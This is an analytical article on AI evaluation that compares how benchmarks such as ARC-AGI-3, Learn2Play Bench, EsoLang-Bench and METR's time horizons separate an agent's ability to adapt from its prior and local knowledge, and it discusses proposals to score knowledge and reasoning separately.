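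Results on other tasks could help, because better adaptation should show up outside grid games, but so far they are mixed. The Next Web notes that Astra only tied with Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, although Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was about twice as high. The tie is only weak evidence against Astra, because programming is so well documented that an agent may seldom need to adapt. But it does show that an agent with twice the ARC-AGI-3 score isn't necessarily twice as useful.

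The most plausible explanation is that Astra adapts better than its predecessors and that practice on interactive puzzles, deliberate or not, also contributed. A model trained on thousands of different games might learn to explore, test guesses and drop the wrong ones, and those habits could carry over to games it has never seen. How far they carry over is unknown. Games with deliberately counterintuitive rules would test this more rigorously, as would unfamiliar tasks that don't look like games.

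The score also gives a reason to question ARC Prize's theory, described in April, that AI reasoning is tied to knowledge of the domain. If Astra had little training on anything similar, the theory is wrong about Astra. If the theory still holds, Astra must have had that knowledge, and its score overstates its ability to adapt. ARC Prize has not chosen between these explanations. It calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

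ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format" and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Their rules never involve chance, and each game has a fixed goal. In a shop, by contrast, the same price can bring different sales on two identical days, and the agent gets no signal that it has finished.

When the foundation released the third version, it was already working on a fourth and planning a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026). The fourth does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes the fourth version's subject as open-ended innovation, a theme ARC Prize also says it is exploring. Prior knowledge will be harder to exclude from such a test, because judges can only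 tell whether an idea is new by comparing it with what people already know.

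## Learn2Play Bench: measuring improvement instead of level

An ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't show how much of an agent's success came from learning during the game and how much from what it already knew. One partial remedy is to have the agent play a game several times and measure how much its score rises. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) does this with 20 new text games whose rules the player has to discover.

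Learn2Play Bench uses newly written games to avoid doubt about whether a model learned something through play or already knew it from training. Fable 5, for example, may have learned its rule about ledges in *Pokémon* in training.

### How the games work

The agent gets a goal, a description of the situation and a list of possible actions. It picks an action, reads the result, and receives a score when the game ends. One complete game is an episode. Some examples:

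- In *SynergyCorp*, the player seeks promotion from a series of bosses. Stealing a colleague's lunch helps, while working hard does not. Objects on a boss's desk give clues to what that boss rewards.
- In *Poisoner*, the player picks dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts and rejects.
- In *Haunted Inn*, the player assigns guests to rooms without knowing which arrangements will bring out the ghosts.
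- In *GemForge*, the player looks for recipes that turn ingredients into valuable gems.

Fifteen games run for five episodes each. The other five are harder, so they run for ten episodes and count three times as much in the average. An agent plays each series of episodes three times, starting each trial with no memory of the others. The model doesn't change during a trial, so the agent can keep what it learns only in its notes or its prompt.

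Ten games repeat the same situation in every episode. The other ten keep the underlying rule but change visible details, such as the king's menu in *Poisoner*. An agent can improve at the repeated games by doing whatever worked before, which is test-specific memory acquired during the test, but it needs the rule when the details change. In one run of *Poisoner*, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of the five episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position.

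### Level and improvement

Li and colleagues convert every score to a scale on which 100 is the best result known or estimated to be possible. They then report two measures of level and two of improvement:

- *Max* is the best score in each trial, averaged over the three trials.
- *Mean* is the average over all episodes.
- *Learning Gain* is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few. It uses two episodes at each end of a five-episode game and three at each end of a ten-episode game.
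- *Learning Slope* is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode.

Here are two invented agents, each playing one trial of a five-episode game:

| | Scores | Max | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow starter | 20, 30, 50, 60, 70 | 70 | 46 | +40 | +13 |
| Fast starter | 80, 85, 85, 90, 90 | 90 | 86 | +7.5 | +2.5 |

The slow starter's gain is (60 + 70)/2 − (20 + 30)/2 = 65 − 25 = 40. The fast starter scores higher in every episode but gains far less, partly because it has little room to improve. Its first two scores average 82.5, so it could gain at most 17.5. It achieved 43% of its possible improvement and the slow starter achieved 53%, so the two are much closer on this measure than in raw gain.

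This also happens in the real results. In *Plague*, two villagers spread an infection without showing symptoms, and the player has to find and isolate them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100 in the first episode of all three trials. Its Mean was 97.3 and its gain was −1.7. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, had a Mean of 58.7 and a gain of +34.2. Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice for this game, despite its lower gain.

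An agent can learn a lot and still show a small gain. Opus 5.5 may have known from its training to look for healthy carriers, or it may have located them during the first episode by watching where people fell ill. Locating them that way would be fast adaptation, but Learning Gain compares whole episodes, so it doesn't count a rule that the agent discovers and uses within the first one.

### Which systems improved most

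Unless the table says otherwise, the models ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness that lets them use files and run commands.

| System | Max | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | +3.71 |
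| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 | +6.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 | +5.66 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | +2.72 |

Among the eleven models tested in OpenCode, Opus 5.5 leads on level and Qwen 3.8 Max leads on improvement. Qwen's 2.2-point lead in gain could easily be chance, because the reported variation between trials implies a standard error of about 3.4. Opus 5.5's 9.9-point lead in Mean is much more secure, at more than four times its standard error. It is safer to say that Qwen improved about as much as Opus 5.5 while scoring lower overall.

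Changing the harness makes a bigger difference. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to Codex raised its gain by 7.7 points, and Opus 5 in Claude Code beat both OpenCode leaders on all four measures. Li and colleagues suggest this is because companies train their models in their own harnesses and adapt the harnesses to the models. If so, the OpenCode ranking partly reflects how well each model works with unfamiliar tools.

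The agents showed more sign of learning than those in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), which played *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times. That game is much more complicated, and one playthrough takes a person two to four hours. But agents in both studies stopped experimenting too early. Epoch AI scored only the last fifth of the playthroughs, so agents could try different decks in the earlier ones without affecting their scores, yet Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. In one run of *GemForge*, Opus 5 saw a combination fail, wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points.

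### What the agent gains from keeping its experience

Opus 5 had a gain of −5.1 when it started each episode with no record of earlier ones, and +21.3 in OpenCode, which keeps that record. But OpenCode also lets the model run calculations and check a plan before acting, while the no-memory harness prompts it for one action at a time.

Adding the full record of earlier episodes to the same simple loop gives a cleaner comparison. That version gained 11.4 points. Keeping the record therefore accounts for 16.5 points of the 26.4-point difference, and the other 9.9 come from OpenCode's other features or from how it uses the record.

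An agent that forgets everything should neither improve nor get worse, but two games account for most of the negative figure. *RedEye* repeats the same situation, so the fall there is probably chance. In *Roommates*, the player sorts nine tenants into three rooms, and the tenants change between episodes. Opus 5 without memory fell by 64.3 points in every trial of this game. Several other systems fell by the same amount, which suggests that the later groups were harder to place with a default guess.

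In games that change between episodes, then, gain reflects both learning and differences in difficulty. An agent whose score stayed the same in *Roommates* would have a gain of zero but might have learned a lot. The 16.5-point difference between agents that played the same sequences with and without memory is therefore better evidence of learning than any single agent's gain.

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement depends on seeing the same situation again, by running a version of the normally changing games in which nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the situation repeated but only 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.10 when the situation repeated and 3.51 when it changed. So Sonnet 5 seems to learn faster than Opus 5 when it can repeat what worked, but more slowly when it has to apply a rule to something new.

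In the tenth episode of one *SynergyCorp* trial, for example, Opus 5 read the objects on each new boss's desk, used what it had learned from earlier bosses, and reached the maximum of 137 points. Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

### Twenty instances and the best of the students

All the results come from one seed per game, which fixes the layout, the characters and some of the hidden rules. The reported margins measure only how much an agent's score varies when it replays the same version of each game. Using other versions might change the scores a lot, since each of the five harder games contributes a tenth of the total.

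The human figures are also less impressive than they look. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the "best human" is whoever scored highest in that game, so the person changes from game to game. If 25 equally skilled players had best scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would still be about 20 points above the average. An agent's Max, by contrast, is an average over three trials. Opus 5 without any memory between episodes did better than the average student on both Max and Mean, although the students improved and Opus 5 didn't.

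People seem to have explored more than the agents. The three best players' action sequences in consecutive episodes had a similarity of 0.54, against 0.66 for agents using Opus 5. Failed experiments lower the average, which may help explain why the best humans combine a high Max with an ordinary Mean. After a setback, they set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time (13 of 39 cases), against 22% for the agents, but this difference could be chance.

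Players still bring general priors, and even some domain knowledge, to new games. The actions have English names that roughly describe what they do. A player can guess that a raft is a way off the island in *Castaway*, or what a key is for in *Dungeon*. In *Lost and Found*, the player has to return property to its owner without giving useful details to impostors, and Opus 5 scored a Mean of 90.3 with no memory between episodes.

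Knowledge can also make an agent learn faster. In *Model Auditor*, the player must work out how an unknown machine turns inputs into outputs. Opus 5 wrote programs to fit possible rules and used Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving equations, to check whether its answer was the only one. The students couldn't use code. A high gain in this game is real learning about the machine, but it draws on mathematics the agent already knew.

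The games won't stay new either. The paper's appendix explains their rules and gives the exact winning combination for the scored version of *Ecosphere*, a game about stocking a habitat with plants and animals. A model trained on the appendix could recall the answer. New seeds would change many of the details, but the model might still know what kind of rule to look for.

### Should stealing lunch earn a promotion?

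Li and colleagues say they made the rules counterintuitive so that agents must learn from the game's feedback instead of relying on expectations about real workplaces. If hard work earned promotion in *SynergyCorp*, an agent that ignored the feedback could still do well. Reversing the rule lets researchers distinguish this agent from one that learns from the feedback.

The obvious objection is that the test penalizes knowledge that is correct in almost every real workplace. An employer wants an agent that assumes stealing is a bad idea without checking.

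I think the penalty should be small for an agent that adapts well. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it is 99% sure that hard work helps, and that each failed attempt is five times as likely if hard work doesn't help. The odds in favour of hard work start at 99 to 1 and fall by a factor of five with each failure. After three failures they are 99 to 125, and the agent should suspect that this office is different. It has 30 actions in each episode, so it need only waste a few of them on a strong belief that is usually correct but wrong here.

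The reversal also lowers level more than improvement. An agent with the wrong expectation starts badly, which reduces its Mean but leaves it more room to improve. Anyone judging whether an agent can revise its beliefs should therefore look at how its scores change, and shouldn't treat a low first score in *SynergyCorp* as a sign of incompetence.

Real jobs do contain facts that go against general knowledge, such as the clumsy function that has to stay because payroll depends on it. But experiments are less risky in the game than at work. A bad guess loses a few points and the next episode starts afresh, whereas a person caught stealing lunch can't start over. Models are also trained to behave decently, so a model might avoid the theft even after noticing that it works. Its score would then depend on that training as well as on its ability to learn.

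The results don't show how much the reversal itself matters. In *SynergyCorp*, Opus 5 had a Mean of 15.2 without memory, 59.1 in OpenCode, and 13.9 with the full record in its prompt but none of OpenCode's tools. The full record included the evidence against hard work, so perhaps the main difficulty was working out the bosses' preferences, which would be hard even if the rules made sense.

Three versions of the game would help answer this: one that rewards hard work, one with invented names for the actions, and the existing one. The difference in results between the first two would show how much correct expectations help, and the difference between the last two would show how much wrong ones hurt. ARC-AGI-3 shows signs of this harm in models that mistook new games for familiar ones, but it has no matched version in which that guess was right.

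## Software work: common languages, rare languages and one team's codebase

Programming lets researchers separate kinds of knowledge that are mixed together in a shop or a game. Repairing a firm's payroll system, for example, takes knowledge of the programming language, general skill at finding faults, and local context. Researchers have removed most of the advantage of knowing the language by setting ordinary problems in languages that hardly anyone uses. They have also timed outsiders and insiders on the same repairs, which gives a rough idea of how much local context helps.

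### Ordinary problems in strange languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers, sorting a list or checking whether brackets balance. Models had to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, whose inventors made them strange on purpose:

- *Brainfuck* has eight one-character commands, which move along a tape of cells and raise or lower the number in a cell by one.
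- *Befunge-98* programs are grids of characters that the computer can read in four directions.
- *Whitespace* ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- *Unlambda* has no variables, only functions that act on other functions.
- *Shakespeare* programs look like plays, and the adjectives in the dialogue determine the numbers.

Each language can in principle express any algorithm that Python can, but there is far less code written in it to learn from. In May 2026, GitHub listed 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

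GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, the best result was nine of 80 (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter of the set.

Every model had the language's full documentation in its prompt, so the results don't show how much the documentation helped. Adding three solved examples raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. Letting a model see its test results and revise the program up to five times helped more, and produced the nine solutions in Befunge-98. Having a second model comment on the errors brought no further improvement.

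In their conference abstract for *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra concluded that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new. That fits ARC Prize's claim that a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge of the domain. But GitHub project counts fit this explanation only loosely. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 tagged projects, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125.

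The languages are also hard by design. To add 12 and 7 in Brainfuck, a program has to read "1" and "2" as separate characters, convert them to a number, do the addition, and convert the answer back into characters, all without named variables. An expert in Brainfuck would still need much longer to write this than a beginner in Python. The 89-point gap therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty, and testing on a newly invented language as convenient as Python would separate the two better.

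### What the same model did with an interpreter

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked, and keep useful code from one problem to the next. They had three submissions per problem and learned only how many hidden tests each passed.

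GPT-5.4 took part in both studies, so its results in Brainfuck show how much the working conditions mattered:

| What GPT-5.4 was able to do | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write one program from the documentation | 2 |
| Write one program after seeing three solved examples | 2 |
| Revise up to five times after seeing test results | 5 |
| Work as an agent, writing all the Brainfuck directly | 29 |
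| Work as an agent, using any method | 79 |

GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across the four languages. Whitespace, in which no model had solved anything, was the easiest of the four for agents. In March, the project page for EsoLang-Bench had reported that OpenAI's Codex reached 13.8% in Brainfuck, and concluded that agents with tools remained far below their level in mainstream languages. About three months later, that conclusion no longer held for the strongest agents.

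The jump from 29 to 79 came from what Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming, in which the agent writes a Python program that writes the Brainfuck. Claude Opus 4.6 first tried to add two integers with 1,884 characters of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck and passed every test. In Python, the agent can name each cell and reuse working code, so it no longer has to remember which cell holds which value. This method was not suggested in the prompt. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code.

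### Lack of reasoning or lack of practice

GPT-5.4 had the same training in both studies, so its poor scores in single attempts can't mean it was unable to reason about these problems or learn these languages. It mainly lacked the chance to try things out.

A human programmer would probably show a similar pattern. Sharma and Chopra don't report a human baseline, but one of them wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using the same documentation as the models. That author also had an interpreter to check each attempt. A good Python programmer who read two pages of instructions and then had to write a sorting program in Brainfuck on paper would very likely get it wrong too.

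Lack of practice doesn't explain everything, though. The weaker agents had the same interpreter and stayed near the bottom, although they are good programmers by the usual measures:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Mean over four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
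| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The agents score within seven points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python repairs whose published answers some models have memorized, but their scores in the esoteric languages differ by as much as 88 points. A company choosing between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 by their SWE-bench Verified scores would think them nearly interchangeable. If its engineers use an in-house configuration language that no model has seen, the esoteric-language scores may be a better guide, although nobody has yet checked whether they predict performance on that kind of work.

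Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach the weaker agents the method. Written advice to build a generator made almost no difference. With a small library of working helper code, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. As with the coded skills in *NetHack*, expertise helped once it was in a form the agent could use. The library contained no solved problems, but it came mainly from Opus 4.6's work on the same problems, so it may suit them unusually well.

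The strongest agents thus did well on a test of unfamiliar languages by using Python, which they already knew well. Without it, they did badly. They still had to learn how Brainfuck behaves, because a generator that gets the rules wrong produces programs that fail. A researcher who wants to measure only how well an agent learns Brainfuck can forbid generators and look at the 29, though most employers would prefer the agent that thought of using Python.

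### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

General expertise and local context are harder to tell apart, because almost nobody measures them separately. The best evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, this isn't the time an agent can work unattended. An agent with a two-hour horizon might need only five minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

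The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. They ranged in length from about a second to 30 hours. Picking the right file from a short list takes a few seconds, for example, while speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years of experience to do most of the longer tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then fitted a curve to each model's results:

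chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. On this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months.

The people who set the task lengths knew their field but not the project. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, a maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same package, or know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR designed its tasks to require little of this context.

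### Five minutes for a maintainer, eighty-one for a contractor

To see how much context matters, Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to fix them and had outside contractors attempt four of the same issues. Maintainers then scored the results, giving 1 to code that could be merged as it was, 0.75 to code that could be merged despite small blemishes, and 0.25 to code that needed minor changes first.

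| Repair | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1, a plotting step that crashed | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 1 |
| Issue 8, weights in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 1 |
| Issue 11, comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The ratio for issue 8 is probably too low because the contractor hadn't quite finished. The contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version.

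Repairing the plotting step therefore takes five minutes or eighty-one, depending on who does it. Whose time is used directly affects the horizon, because METR's formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. If every task becomes 12 times longer, every model's horizon does too, even though no model has improved.

Contractor times also seemed to predict the models' results better. Issue 11 was among the quickest for maintainers, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed to complete it in about 30 attempts between them. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and β set to 1 for illustration, the formula gives o1 an 89% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 30% chance of completing a ninety-three-minute one. The 30% figure fits the repeated failures better. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the models did worse than maintainer times would predict but about as well as contractor times would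 predict, though six small tasks are weak evidence.

Contractors often had trouble because they lacked general domain knowledge, and they asked questions like "what is bootstrapping again?" The models knew the tools and techniques but, like well-read new employees, lacked local knowledge and struggled with the larger context of a real codebase.

### Whether context multiplies the time or adds to it

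The ratios in the table range from 5.7 to 18.6, but the differences between the two times vary much less, at 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes. These contractors seem to have needed roughly 80 minutes to find their way around the codebase, whatever the size of the repair.

How context saves time affects what a horizon means inside a real codebase. Suppose a model has a horizon of 110 minutes in contractor time. If context divides the contractor's time by a constant factor, about 12 on average here, the model can do tasks that take a maintainer nine minutes. If context saves a fixed 80 minutes, the model can do tasks that take a maintainer half an hour. For a horizon of 16 hours, the two assumptions give 77 minutes and 14 hours 40 minutes of maintainer time.

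A further comparison by Kwa and colleagues suggests that working in an unfamiliar codebase adds a roughly fixed amount of time. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours in the codebase. On four repairs in the under-15-minute group, METR's contractors took 33 minutes on average, against an estimate of about four. On two repairs in the one-to-four-hour group, they took 132 minutes, against an estimate of 120.

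If so, assuming more context shrinks the short horizons by the largest factor, which makes progress look faster. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified with the estimated human times, while o1's horizons were 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. The doubling time for recent models was 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the human times may explain the difference.

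Ten repairs are very little evidence, and the extra time a newcomer needs can't be 80 minutes everywhere. Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks before they contribute anything of value. Repairing one plotting script requires knowing a few files, but redesigning the payroll system requires knowing most of the code and the people who depend on it. The extra time probably grows with how much of the organisation a task affects.

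How often someone has to learn the codebase also matters. A contractor who took a second issue from the same repository would presumably need much less time to get started. An agent that begins every task with an empty memory has to learn the codebase again each time, although it can read far faster than a person. Agents in Learn2Play Bench did better when they kept a record of earlier games, which suggests that good notes would help here too, at least with facts that someone has written down or that the agent can discover for itself.

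### Developers who know their own code

METR's productivity studies give AI tools to people who already have local context. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) is a randomized trial that used live tasks from open-source repositories. According to Willison's summary, METR recruited 16 experienced developers and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

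It is surprising that tools built on then-current models slowed these developers down in the same year that METR estimated o3's time horizon at 110 minutes. Local context may explain the slowdown. A maintainer who can fix something in five minutes gains little from an assistant that first has to learn the codebase, and loses time explaining the project to it or correcting its mistakes.

The study can't establish that explanation, because METR didn't have the same developers work on code they didn't know. The developers may also have had high standards, or little practice with the tools.

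METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate is a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, and both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely the ones where AI helps most. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made this worse.

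The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Such projects have less history, so if missing local context were the main obstacle, one might expect AI to help these developers more. The estimated benefit for them was lower, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference is very weak evidence. The two studies are compatible with local context being very valuable, but they don't measure its value. The comparison of contractors with maintainers is still more direct evidence, though it is small.

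### Where the horizons stand in 2026

In May 2026, METR's time-horizon chart put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, roughly nine times o3's figure from the year before. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of those tasks are that long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the chart as ending with Claude Mythos Preview, so the chart gives no clear reading for the strongest models of late 2026.

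A model's horizon also depends on the success rate required. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. They caution that any horizon is relative to a field, a set of tasks, and the skill and context of the people who set the times. Computers score all of METR's tasks, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with other people or agents. Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks for 16 sources of "messiness", such as novelty or scarce resources. Each additional source lowered success by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. But success improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

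Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks to see how well the time a task takes people tracks its difficulty for a model. Human time hardly tracks difficulty for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement of human time and used an expert's estimate.

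The flat stretch may partly reflect the time people spend getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This time makes a task longer but not much harder for a model.

### What the time horizon counts as capability

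METR's measure already gives models credit for domain knowledge. The tasks use ordinary Python and standard statistics, so an agent can apply what it learned about them in training. The way human time is counted increases this credit. In the recordings, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. That time counts towards the length of the task, but a model that remembers the information from training can skip this step.

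METR tries to keep test-specific memory out of the measure by not publishing most of the longer tasks. The measure also mostly excludes local context, because METR wrote the tasks so that an outsider could do them.

Anyone who treats a long time horizon as evidence of autonomy, as many forecasters do, has therefore accepted that knowledge from training counts. They can't consistently dismiss a good *NetHack* score on the grounds that the agent had read the guides. But a long horizon doesn't show that an agent will be competent when deployed. An agent could have a 16-hour horizon on self-contained tasks and still fail at a five-minute repair in a codebase whose history it doesn't know.

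Kwa and colleagues suggest that this problem may shrink as horizons grow. They chose one month of work as a milestone partly because new employees take about that long to start being useful, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context as an employee does. That would follow if the month-long tasks involved joining a team and learning how it works, but not if they came with complete instructions, which would remove the need to learn anything local.

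Agents in 2025 were often bad at this kind of learning even when they had the information. In one task, METR told agents that a file in their workspace described the interface they had to use. The agents typically guessed at the interface and opened the file only after an error.

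## Proposals to score knowledge separately

When an agent guesses wrong about how an interface works, it may have lacked the facts, or it may have had them in a file and never looked. The outcome score is equally low in both cases. If researchers could score knowledge and reasoning separately, they could tell these failures apart. An employer could then use both scores, and a forecaster interested in adaptation could ignore the knowledge score, without anyone having to decide whether a single total should include knowledge.

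### Cattell's distinction

Psychologists have long made a similar distinction in people. In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell divided human intelligence into two parts. *Fluid* intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which earlier learning gives little help, such as choosing the shape that completes an abstract pattern. *Crystallized* intelligence is what a person has acquired from schooling and experience, such as vocabulary. People who reason well usually learn more, so the two tend to go together, but not always. A lawyer of 70 may solve pattern puzzles more slowly than she did at 25 and still know far more law.

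John Horn and John Carroll later extended this scheme into Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which guides the design of most modern intelligence tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include comprehension-knowledge (roughly, general knowledge) and, separately, domain-specific knowledge.

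### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as an educated adult's. It scores ten abilities out of ten points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
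| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The first three abilities gain most from large amounts of training text. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points available for them, but only 28 of the other 70. The separate scores also show that general knowledge rose by one point between the two models and reasoning on new problems by seven, although general knowledge had only two points left to gain.

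The knowledge score covers very little of the knowledge at issue in the earlier cases, so an agent could score ten out of ten without having read anything about *NetHack* or Django. It measures common sense and the science, social science, history and culture that most educated people have come across, such as the main goals of the Congress of Vienna. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialized know-how with economic value, and none of their ten abilities corresponds to McGrew's domain-specific knowledge.

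Adaptation is listed as a separate skill worth one of the ten points for reasoning. The example task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, is told only whether each choice was right, and must notice when the rule changes. Both models scored zero. Mastering this skill would add one point to a model's total, the same as GPT-5 would gain by filling the remaining gap in its knowledge of culture. Other parts of the reasoning score also bear on adaptation, such as the four points for working out rules from examples, but the whole reasoning category is worth no more than auditory processing.

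Long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience, is worth ten points. In one test, the model must format a balance sheet to match a standard the user discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on this ability, which an agent would need to build up local context.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think long prompts or search tools make up for the missing memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that keeping everything in the prompt is inefficient and fails once a task needs weeks of accumulated context. The worry is reasonable for long jobs, but giving the model a zero still understates what a deployed agent can retain. Fox and colleagues' *NetHack* agent did much better over five games when it could search a log of earlier play. An employer would care little that the memory was in a file, provided the agent consulted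 it at the right time.

### Objections to the weights

Factor analysis, the statistical method behind the theory, can show which abilities vary separately among people, but not how much each one is worth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed independently of any debate about AI, from the later decisions about adapting the tests to machines and choosing the weights, which it says need disclosure. Hendrycks and colleagues disclose these decisions. They write that other weights could be reasonable, and that the total could mislead because a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

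Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores up at all, because a sum lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

score = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here each *s* is the score on one ability. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, the weakest abilities lower the result more. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score falls from 58% (his figures differ slightly from the published table) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. A system that scored 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth would fall from 90% to under 40%.

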